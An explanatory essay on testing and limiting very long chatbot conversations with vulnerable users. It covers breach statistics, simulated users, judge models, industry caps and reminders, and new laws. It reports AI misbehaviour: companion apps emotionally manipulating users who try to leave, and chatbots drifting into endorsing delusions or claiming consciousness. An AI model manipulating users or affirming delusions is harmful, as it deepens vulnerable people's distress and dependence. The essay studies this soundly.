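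Selection can also make a model look safer over time. Suppose that, of 100 conversations, 50 are fragile and have a 50% chance of failing in each stretch, while 50 are sturdy and have a 2% chance. About 26 fail in the first stretch. Most of the survivors are sturdy, so the failure rate drops from 26% to 18% in the second stretch, although no conversation became safer. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes the same problem in medical trials. When two treatments remove fragile patients at different speeds, comparing the survivors no longer compares the treatments fairly.

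This may explain an odd result in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which measured how long nine models kept to a correct answer when a user challenged it up to eight times. An abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply raised the risk of an error, but a larger total amount of change was associated with a lower risk. The researchers suggest that models adapt. Another possibility is that only conversations in which the model was already less likely to make an error lasted long enough to accumulate so much change.

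#### One number for comparing models

A useful summary is the average number of turns before the first breach, where a conversation with no breach counts as the full length of the test. Statisticians call this restricted mean survival time. In the example, it is about 88 turns out of 100, assuming breaches are spread evenly within each stretch.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used this measure for an AI version of the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two later. In 84,540 runs, models could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one, and they waited an average of 16.5 steps. The reasons they gave were mostly about craving early on, and later more about fatigue or weighing costs and benefits. A team testing emotional conversations should record the kind of breach as well as its timing,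 because an early promise that all will be well needs a different remedy from a late endorsement of a delusion.

### How many conversations are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So finding no failures in 300 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1%.

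If n conversations produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. Small failure rates matter because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 1% would mean 12,000 failures a week.

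Detecting drift takes large samples too. A test needs about 200 conversations at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, and about 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The 100 conversations in the example above would probably be too few.

The conversations also have to be independent. Thirty conversations with the same simulated barista resemble one another, so they provide less information than conversations with 30 different people. A standard correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per profile and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 10 profiles, 30 conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 conversations count as only about 77 independent ones. Even if none of them showed a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 4%. Turns within a single conversation are also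 correlated, so 300 turns don't count as 300 independent tests.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that better testers can achieve more than larger samples. Suppose a skilled tester can draw a harmful reply from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If that tester fails once, the result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence on whether a model fails 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. But if a tester succeeds with 90% of both safe and unsafe models, a failure provides no evidence. Before using an aggressive simulated user, a team should check that it draws harmful replies from unsafe models more often than from safe ones.

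Even a huge sample is weak evidence about real use if the test conversations are unlike real ones. Kaur lists similarity to real conversations as a separate condition, along with evidence that a model has become safer in general and has not just learned to pass the test.

### Whether simulated users are realistic enough

The most obvious objection to this protocol is that simulated users don't get tired or need sleep. A simulated user playing someone who has been awake for 30 hours won't fall asleep mid-sentence or wake up the next day feeling differently.

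Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and showed little realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a related experiment by Naous and colleagues, who trained simulators on real users' messages. Assistants performed substantially worse with these more realistic simulators.

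Most of these comparisons involved practical tasks, so the gap may differ for emotional conversations. A lack of frustration would matter a great deal in the latter, because a simulated user who rarely takes offence gives the model few chances to repair the relationship after a conflict. However, adaptive simulated patients, such as the one Cheng and colleagues used, probably press harder than most real people would.

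Mental health simulations have had mixed results. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 90 simulated conversations from VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They rated the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realistic symptoms and 2.9 for realistic communication, and their main complaint was repetition.

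Clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users disclosed distress matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. If a simulated user meant to hide suicidal thoughts keeps revealing them, the test becomes too easy. Testers should check what the simulated users actually wrote before reporting how well a model handles guarded people.

Testers who read conversations one at a time can miss other problems. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends comparing whole groups of simulated and real users on the same tasks. A simulated user who writes a tidy paragraph every time may seem plausible, but five hundred who all do so don't resemble the public. For long emotional chats, the comparison should cover message length, pauses, changes of subject and how often people stop replying. The survey also cites evidence that simulators represent some demographic and dialect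 groups less faithfully than others, so testers should check these groups separately.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. Simulation is probably good enough for finding failures and comparing models under the same conditions, but it is much less suitable for estimating how many real people come to harm. Replaying real transcripts and having clinicians play patients can help to check the results, since each method has different weaknesses. For instance, a replayed user can't react to the new model, and a clinician can't reproduce the state of someone who has talked to a chatbot for weeks with little sleep.

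### When judge models make mistakes

Bentley and colleagues also tested whether judge models could replace clinicians. Three clinicians graded each conversation, and four judge models applied the same criteria. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge model and the clinicians' majority view, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That is good agreement, but the judges caught only 77–85% of the cases that most clinicians rated highly harmful, depending on the model. The judges gave almost the same grades when they repeated the task, so running one judge five times would mostly repeat its mistakes. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining judges from different developers and not letting a model grade itself.

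Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an earlier version of the judge was more lenient than clinicians. The later version that Bentley and colleagues tested was too harsh about as often as it was too lenient.

False alarms are more likely in longer conversations. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly report at least one breach in 63% of safe 100-turn conversations. A clinician should therefore read every reply that the judge marks as a first breach, along with a random sample of the replies it passes.

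Testers can use that sample to correct the overall rate. If the judge catches a share s of real breaches and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, the true rate is roughly:

(share of replies flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a judge flags 10% of replies, catches 80% of real breaches and wrongly flags 4% of good replies, the estimated true breach rate is (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04), or about 8%.

The judge may also become less accurate as the transcript gets longer. Testers can check this by inserting the same known bad reply at turns 10, 50 and 200 and seeing whether the judge flags it each time. Without this check, a change in the judge's accuracy could be mistaken for drift in the model under test.

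### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians do not always agree as closely as they did in the VERA-MH study. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. The psychiatrists had a 90-minute training session and detailed instructions, but their overall agreement was 0.15, compared with 0.77 on the same measure in the VERA-MH study. They disagreed most about replies to psychosis, suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

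Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different standards, not because they were careless. One mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. The third wanted more attention to culture and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI. They gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the third almost always gave it a 2, so averaging their scores produces a 3 that neither believed was right.

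Several things may explain why clinicians agreed more in the VERA-MH study. They answered more concrete questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They read whole conversations instead of isolated replies. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback between rounds of grading. Outside clinicians might agree less. Even in this study, the most common disagreement was between one clinician who considered a reply best practice and another who considered it highly harmful.

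Testers can ask clinicians to agree on whether specific events happened, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion or providing a crisis number. Where clinicians disagree about what good care is, testers should report a result for each standard. A model that passes every standard is a safer choice than one that passes only on average.

### Measuring the person

Studies of people should track outcomes during the conversation and in the days afterwards. Most of the outcomes below come from Morrin and colleagues. Studies should also measure contact with other people, since trials have linked chatbot use to reduced human contact.

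| Outcome | What to ask or record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure the person is, from 0 to 100, of a belief stated in their own words | Before and after the chat, at planned points during it, and the next day |
| Openness | What evidence, if any, could change their mind | Before and after the chat |
| Arousal | How calm or activated they feel, using a slider | Before and after the chat, and at planned points during it |
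| Urge to continue | How hard it would be to stop now | At planned points and at the end |
| Sleep | Hours slept compared with usual, from a diary or wrist sensor | The next morning and for the following week |
| Contact with others | Whom they saw or spoke to, and any plans they cancelled | The next day and a week later |
| Use of support | Whether they contacted the person or service the chatbot suggested | A week later |

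A fall in certainty would help a user who believes that colleagues are sending coded threats, but could harm a user who is sure that a friend would want to hear from them. Researchers should decide which direction counts as improvement before seeing the results.

Repeated questions are useful because people may change suddenly. Therapy researchers have found "sudden gains", in which a patient improves sharply within a session or between two sessions. A single questionnaire at the end can't show when that happened. With several, researchers can check whether a reply that questioned a delusion came before or after the user became less certain of it.

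Asking someone during a conversation how certain they are could itself calm them or make them think again. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to answer questions during the chat and others to answer only before and after it. If the two groups have different outcomes, the questions during the chat had an effect.

Even with good measures, comparing people who chose long chats with people who chose short ones would introduce selection bias, because the two groups may already differ. A better study would randomly assign participants to different versions of the assistant. Morrin and colleagues suggest comparing levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation. They also warn that some questionnaires may not suit teenagers, people with severe mental illness or people with cognitive impairments.

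### The cost of long tests

A model has to process far more than ten times as much text in a 200-turn conversation as in a 20-turn one, because it processes the earlier conversation again before each reply. If every turn adds 250 tokens, it processes about 50,000 tokens over 20 turns and 5 million over 200, nearly 100 times as many. Software can reduce the difference by reusing some of the earlier work, but human graders still have ten times as much to read.

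A team can limit the cost by running many short conversations, fewer medium ones and a small number of very long ones. Morrin and colleagues also suggest grading overlapping stretches of a long transcript, such as turns 1–20 and then 11–30. Graders would have less to read at once but could miss a link between a remark at turn 5 and a reply at turn 180.

Short tests could also replace long ones if they predict the long tests' results. To check, a team would run a range of models to 200 turns and compare their rankings at turns 10 and 200. GPT-4o's replies to "Lee" became much riskier as the transcript grew while Grok's hardly changed, so the early gap between them would have been misleading. The team would need to repeat the check for new models, because a short test that worked for one generation might fail for the next.

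### Research with vulnerable people

Researchers can't ethically leave suicidal people alone with a chatbot. But vulnerable people already use chatbots, and if all research excluded them, nobody would learn how chatbots affect them.

Researchers can reduce the risk by working in stages. They could start with simulated users and clinicians playing patients, as Judd and colleagues did, and then run short studies with low-risk volunteers. Only versions of the assistant that passed these stages would be tested with people already in psychiatric care, with a clinician watching and clear rules for stopping. These safeguards would make the study less like talking to a chatbot alone at night, so its results might look better than those of ordinary use.

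For the most serious outcomes, Morrin and colleagues propose a monitoring system instead of an experiment. Clinicians would send in short reports of suspected cases, and patients could donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link these to health records of hospital admissions, changes of medication, self-harm and use of mental health law. They would store names separately, remove identifying details and strictly limit access.

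Such a system would be much more informative than newspaper reports and lawsuits, but it would miss people who never see a clinician. To calculate how often harm occurs, researchers would also need to know how many people had similar conversations without being harmed. Developers have most of that information.

Someone who agrees to donate a transcript while manic may feel differently after recovering, so researchers should ask for consent again later and let them withdraw the transcript. Transcripts can also contain private details about partners, children and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

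## Reminders, caps and other limits now in use

Companies have limited long chats since 2023, mostly without publishing evidence of how the limits affect users. Some limits depend on a timer or a turn count, so they apply in the same way to a frightened person and a programmer. Others depend on what the user writes, so they can identify people in danger but will sometimes flag people who are not.

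### Microsoft's cap on Bing chats

In February 2023 Microsoft capped its new Bing chatbot at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the context.

Microsoft added that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. This suggests that few people would notice the cap, but people in distress may well be over-represented in that 1%.

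The session limit clears the context every few turns, which removes most of the earlier text that could cause drift, and the daily limit reduces the user's accumulated exposure. At his average pace of 17 exchanges an hour, Allan Brooks would have reached the session limit after about 18 minutes and the daily limit after about three hours.

After complaints on social media, Microsoft soon raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Digital Trends reported that the limits were 10 and 120 by 8 March. At Brooks's pace, 120 turns would take seven hours. Microsoft wanted to keep the model on topic and did not mention users' mood or sleep in its announcements.

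### Break reminders in ChatGPT

In August 2025, ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up saying that the user has been chatting a while and asking, "is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI announced the reminders in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) but did not say how many minutes or turns trigger them. It planned to keep adjusting their timing and did not report whether they affected how long people stayed.

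A reminder like this could help someone who has lost track of time, but someone who believes that global payments are about to collapse has an obvious reason to press "Keep chatting", which takes one tap.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company also treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. Someone who accepts every break but comes back every night would count as a success on that measure. In Kirk's trial, though, some people's wish to continue grew even as their enjoyment fell, so returning is weak evidence of benefit.

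### Switching sensitive messages to another model

Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to send sensitive messages to a model other than the one the user chose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said at the time that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who don't ask may notice only a change in tone.

OpenAI listed the switch among several changes in October 2025 and estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common, depending on the type of conversation. The company gave no separate figure for the switch, and most of the reduction probably came from retraining the default model.

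A system that looks for emergencies will raise many false alarms because emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 100 in every million. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise almost 10,000 false alarms, about 111 for each real case it caught. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

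False alarms matter less if the response is mild. A person who mentions a sleepless night with a new baby loses little if a more careful model answers one message, but would lose much more if the false alarm locked their account for the night.

### Claude's ability to end a chat

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is for extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, such as requests for sexual content involving minors. Claude may use it only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or if the user explicitly asks it to end the chat. Anthropic directs Claude not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

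The user then sees the notice "Claude has ended this chat", with buttons to start a new chat or give feedback, as Anthropic's demonstration shows. They can't add messages to the old thread, but they can open a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Anthropic developed the feature mainly because it is unsure whether its models have welfare that matters morally. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress when users sought harmful content. The feature therefore does little to limit session length. Brooks was polite to ChatGPT and made no abusive requests, so his three weeks of conversation would not have triggered it.

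There is little public evidence of how often Claude ends chats. A reporter tried to provoke it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but the model kept talking. One attempt can't show whether the feature works, though the result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nearly all users will never see it.

### Stricter limits for minors

Users under 18 face tighter limits, and their effect depends on whether the company knows who is under 18.

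#### Character.AI

Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, set the strictest limits. After several lawsuits over harm to children, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would shrink over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. The company planned to offer them videos, stories and streams with characters instead.

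Character.AI reduced access gradually and gave an end date, so users had time to prepare. The loss could still be painful, since even the light users in Kirk's trial grew sadder about conversations ending when they were about to lose access. Character.AI's change could have been a natural experiment on how losing the chats affects attached users, but no results seem to be public.

Character.AI announced a new age-checking system along with its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. Official guidance differs on how well the ban works. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, states that under-18s can no longer have these chats, but the Welsh government's education site, Hwb, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily give a false one.

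All Character.AI users may soon lose access to the platform. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and hoped to complete a sale by late November or early December. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service was still running and that they could export their data, but that the company would wind the platform down if no buyer offered to continue it.

#### ChatGPT for Teens

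OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026. It reminds them to take a break after 90 minutes of use within any three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). This reminder is harder to avoid than one based on unbroken use. Three half-hour chats with 20-minute gaps would trigger it, whereas a timer that restarted after each gap would reach only 30 minutes.

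Teenagers and parents can also set Quiet Hours, a cap that makes ChatGPT unavailable at chosen times, including overnight. But someone has to switch it on beforehand, and the teenager most at risk may not have a parent who does. The app shows repeated cues that ChatGPT is an AI. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the model shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

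OpenAI applies these settings to anyone who gives an age under 18 and to accounts that its software classifies as belonging to a minor. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the software with accounts registered to adults. None switched to the teen version over many days of use, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

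The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reported that the new version missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made. The institute sent more than 4,000 prompts, repeating the same ones before and after the launch. Testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parental alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

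The institute suspects that alerts depend on accumulated history. If so, they would work for a teenager who declines slowly but miss one whose first conversation is about suicide. The institute receives some funding from makers of the products it tests, and says it keeps full control over its results.

### Safety summaries

Starting a new chat can stop a conversation that has gone wrong from affecting the model's replies, but it can also remove the evidence that the user is in danger. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he is thinking of killing himself, and on Thursday asks in a new chat for help giving away his belongings. Without Monday's message, the second request looks like ordinary decluttering.

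In August 2025, OpenAI said it was researching how to keep its safeguards working across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes its solution. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory feature that personalises its replies.

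In principle, a summary can keep a warning, such as that a user recently mentioned suicide, and drop the rest of the transcript. This makes sense because models tend to continue patterns from their own earlier replies, which the summary leaves out. But summaries can be wrong. In more than 4,000 checks, OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary, such as one that treats a novelist's plot as a confession, could affect later chats until it expires.

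OpenAI tested the May update on difficult conversations and reported how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply, but it did not publish the rates before and after the update. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 10% to 15%, which would leave ChatGPT failing 85% of the time, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave it failing 10% of the time.

The figures do limit how good the earlier results can have been. No rate can exceed 100%, so a rate that grew by half can't have started above about 67% (100% ÷ 1.5). The table applies the same calculation to all four results.

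| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible rate of safe replies before |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

So in the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, at least a third of the replies fell short before the update, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points. The conversations were deliberately hard, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The results for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. In everyday chats, users had no clear preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

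The summaries announced in May covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI's August 2025 statement had described someone who hasn't slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. A growing mania like this may involve no threat to anyone until very late. Brooks never threatened himself or others in the published extracts, so a new chat would probably have started without any note about his sleep or his discoveries.

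### What the law requires

New York and California were among the first American states to put reminder intervals into law. New York's statute, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers AI companions, meaning systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.

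California's definition depends on what a system can do, while New York's depends on what its makers designed it to do, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT fits California's definition more easily. Both laws exclude bots used only for customer service.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table gives the two state laws as enacted and the Chinese rules as drafted; any final version of the Chinese rules may differ.

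| | Who receives reminders | When | What the reminder must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
| California | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human |
| China (draft) | All users of human-like AI services | After two hours of continuous use | Pause the session |

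An adult in California is entitled to a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Neither state law requires a company to end a session, however long it lasts. The laws also don't specify how long a pause must be to restart the three hours, so each company has to decide whether a ten-minute break is enough.

Brooks's conversation averaged more than 14 hours a day, so New York's rule would have required about five notices a day telling him that ChatGPT was not human. He already knew that, and none of the notices the law requires would have addressed his false belief, which was about mathematics.

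Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. California requires companies to publish this procedure and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

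The Chinese draft went further than either. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, it required a person to take over the conversation and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies offering emotional companionship had to provide an easy way to exit and could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave. The draft also required a minors' mode with time limits.

Utah took another approach with House Bill 452 (2025), which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, whenever the user asks, and at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for more than seven days. Someone who talks to one for hours every night might therefore see the notice only once unless they ask.

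### Whether reminders change behaviour

The most relevant large studies of interruptions come from gambling and phone use. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that appeared on a gambling website after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. With a simple message, 0.67% of players who reached that point stopped. A fuller message, which also told them that few people play so many games, raised this to 1.39%, so more than 98% still kept playing.

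TikTok's default time limit for teenagers seems to have had a similarly small effect. After an hour, they have to enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents made public through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, average use fell just over 1%, from about 108.5 minutes a day before the limit to 107 after it.

Limits that people set for themselves have worked better. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American adults and offered a random subset an app for setting daily time limits on other apps. Over 12 weeks, the offer reduced use of the most tempting apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people decided before they were tempted. Quiet Hours in ChatGPT also let people decide in advance.

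It's unclear how well these results apply to people in distress. Gamblers and TikTok users mostly want entertainment, whereas someone having a panic attack wants relief and may feel unable to stop. Reminders might work even less well for people in distress, or they might work better if the person was hoping for a reason to go to bed. People in mania often feel little need for sleep, and a limit they set a week earlier may seem absurd when it takes effect.

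#### The objection to "I am not human"

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that the reminders required by law could do harm. They say most people who confide in a chatbot already know what it is, so a reminder is unlikely to protect them. It may also remind an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human, and leave them feeling lonelier. The researchers want studies of when and how to give reminders before lawmakers rely on them.

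This argument is drawn from related research, and a trial could prove it wrong. It is most convincing for a lonely user who has no false beliefs about the chatbot. It is less convincing for someone like "Lee", the simulated user whose chatbot claimed to be developing consciousness, because he was losing sight of the fact that the notice states. But a standard notice might not persuade him, because after a hundred turns of the chatbot claiming to be conscious, he could easily read the notice as the company's attempt to silence it.

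Morrin and colleagues raise a related concern that people may leave if safety measures interrupt too often or seem rigid. In some cases that would be good, but a user could also move to an app with fewer safeguards.

California's reminder combines two messages that could have opposite effects. "Take a break" might help someone sleep, while "this is not a human" might make them feel worse, and a study of the combined notice couldn't separate their effects. A better trial would randomly assign people to receive one message, the other, both or neither, and measure loneliness and sleep as well as minutes of use.

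### Apps that prolong a goodbye

A reminder may achieve little if the chatbot then talks the user out of leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies from six popular companion apps to users' goodbye messages. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some made the user feel guilty for going so soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back. One app, Flourish, which was also associated with a faster fall in students' loneliness, used none of these tactics.

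The researchers then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with an AI companion and said goodbye. Some received an ordinary farewell and others a manipulative one. The most effective tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as those who received the ordinary farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Many recognised the manipulation, and the more clinging or coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app.

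A ratio of 14 can reflect a small absolute difference, since people who receive a normal farewell send almost nothing after it. The experiments used short chats with members of the general public, so they don't measure how many hours such replies add for someone attached to a character. They still show that a chatbot's wording, which developers can change directly, can affect when people leave. Of the rules described above, only the Chinese draft dealt with the moment when a user leaves.

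## Whether a model should limit or restructure a very long session

Some people have come to great harm in very long sessions, so it seems obvious that an assistant should stop sooner. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The assistant's replies become less safe as a session gets longer.
2. Each further hour helps the user less, or does harm.
3. A limit reduces the time people spend with chatbots and doesn't just move it to another app.
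4. Ending the session does less harm than continuing it.

Unsafe replies and harm to the user are each a reason to end a session. But a limit helps only if it prevents more harm than the ending causes, and it prevents less if people continue elsewhere. If half of the extra time moved to an equally risky app, the limit would prevent only half of the harm from those hours, without reducing any harm caused by the ending.

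### Whether longer sessions do more harm

The best objection to the premise that replies get worse over a long session is that some models become more careful. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were more protective after 116 turns with "Lee" than in a fresh chat, so a cap would have stopped them when they were most useful. But GPT-5.4 did worse when it had more of a real user's troubled history, and a user's exposure accumulates even if the model never drifts. The premise is therefore true of some models and uncertain for the rest. Where drift is the problem, clearing or summarising the context may fix it without making the person stop talking.

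The evidence that users benefit less as the hours pass is weaker, because no known trial has randomly assigned session length. Cutting screen time doesn't always improve health. In 2021 China banned minors from gaming on weekdays and allowed them one hour a day at weekends. In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang found that they spent much less time on games and the internet overall, but their health and schoolwork did not measurably improve. Games differ from chatbots, though, and most of those children were not in distress. Another hour awake is probably harmful for someone becoming manic, regardless of the replies, but for most other people it is unproven that the benefit declines as a session goes on.

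### Whether people would go elsewhere

Research on limits in other apps is fairly encouraging. *SwitchTube* (2026), a study of an alternative YouTube app, cites earlier work in which tools for limiting one platform did not shift people's time to others. Results from China's limits on gaming time are mixed. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023) found no such reduction, but it covered only one segment of the games industry. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that most young people complied with the stricter 2021 rule and that gaming fell among all players, not just heavy ones.

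However, the Chinese rule was national, while a chatbot company can limit only its own product. A person in distress also has a stronger reason to look for a substitute than someone trying to watch fewer videos. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed a user who switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to continue with a subject. Switching isn't always bad. Allan Brooks lost his belief in his discoveries after describing them to Gemini, which had not taken part in the earlier conversation.

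Crisis lines have faced a similar problem for decades, because a small group of callers makes most of the calls. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) describes a few trials that limited the number and length of calls or gave each frequent caller one regular counsellor. These measures showed promise in reducing calls and, to a lesser extent, suicidality. But much of this research was old, with small or unrepresentative samples.

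Pirkis and colleagues proposed a voluntary scheme in which a frequent caller would have a specially trained counsellor and agreed calling times. The calls might become less frequent, from daily to weekly to monthly, and anyone in acute crisis could still ring the ordinary line. They wanted a randomised trial to count each person's total calls, in case people used both services. This limit would come with more skilled help than callers had before, whereas a cap on chatbot use usually only reduces access.

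### What is known about endings

#### Dropping out of therapy

*Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting* cites average therapy dropout rates of about 19% to 46%, depending partly on whether "dropout" means attending few sessions, leaving before recovery or leaving without the therapist's agreement.

People who drop out of therapy tend to do worse. Saxon and colleagues found that 12% of dropouts recovered, compared with 60% of those who finished. But people often leave because therapy isn't working, and they would have a low recovery rate even if leaving did them no harm.

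*Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs* shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a bad ending from the effect of having less therapy. People who completed therapy improved by about one standard deviation. Depression fell by 0.43 standard deviations among those who left because of a problem with the therapy, and by 0.37 among those who left for reasons such as moving house. If a bad ending were the main reason people improved less, the second group should have done better than the first. Completers also had more therapy, averaging 28 sessions compared with 13 for those who left over a problem.

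#### Endings that someone else imposes

Dropouts choose to leave, so they are a poor model for users whom a chatbot cuts off. *Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025) reviewed 67 studies of how therapy ends. Patients felt more hurt and angry when the therapist was the one to end therapy. Forced endings often left them with regret and a sense that they still needed treatment. When therapists simply stopped replying, patients felt frustrated, anxious and resentful, and often wondered what they had done wrong, though these feelings faded.

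An ending that the therapist initiates isn't necessarily harmful. The review cites studies in which outcomes were better when the therapist initiated the ending or both sides agreed on it than when the patient decided alone. Therapists who discussed the ending in advance also tended to see better results. This could be because therapy that is going well is easier to end well.

According to *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, the rate of suicide attempts is higher in the first three months after discharge from a psychiatric hospital than in the next five years combined. Hospitals admit people because they are already in danger, so discharge may not cause the attempts. The figure still strongly supports follow-up when intensive support stops.

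#### Interrupted crisis contact

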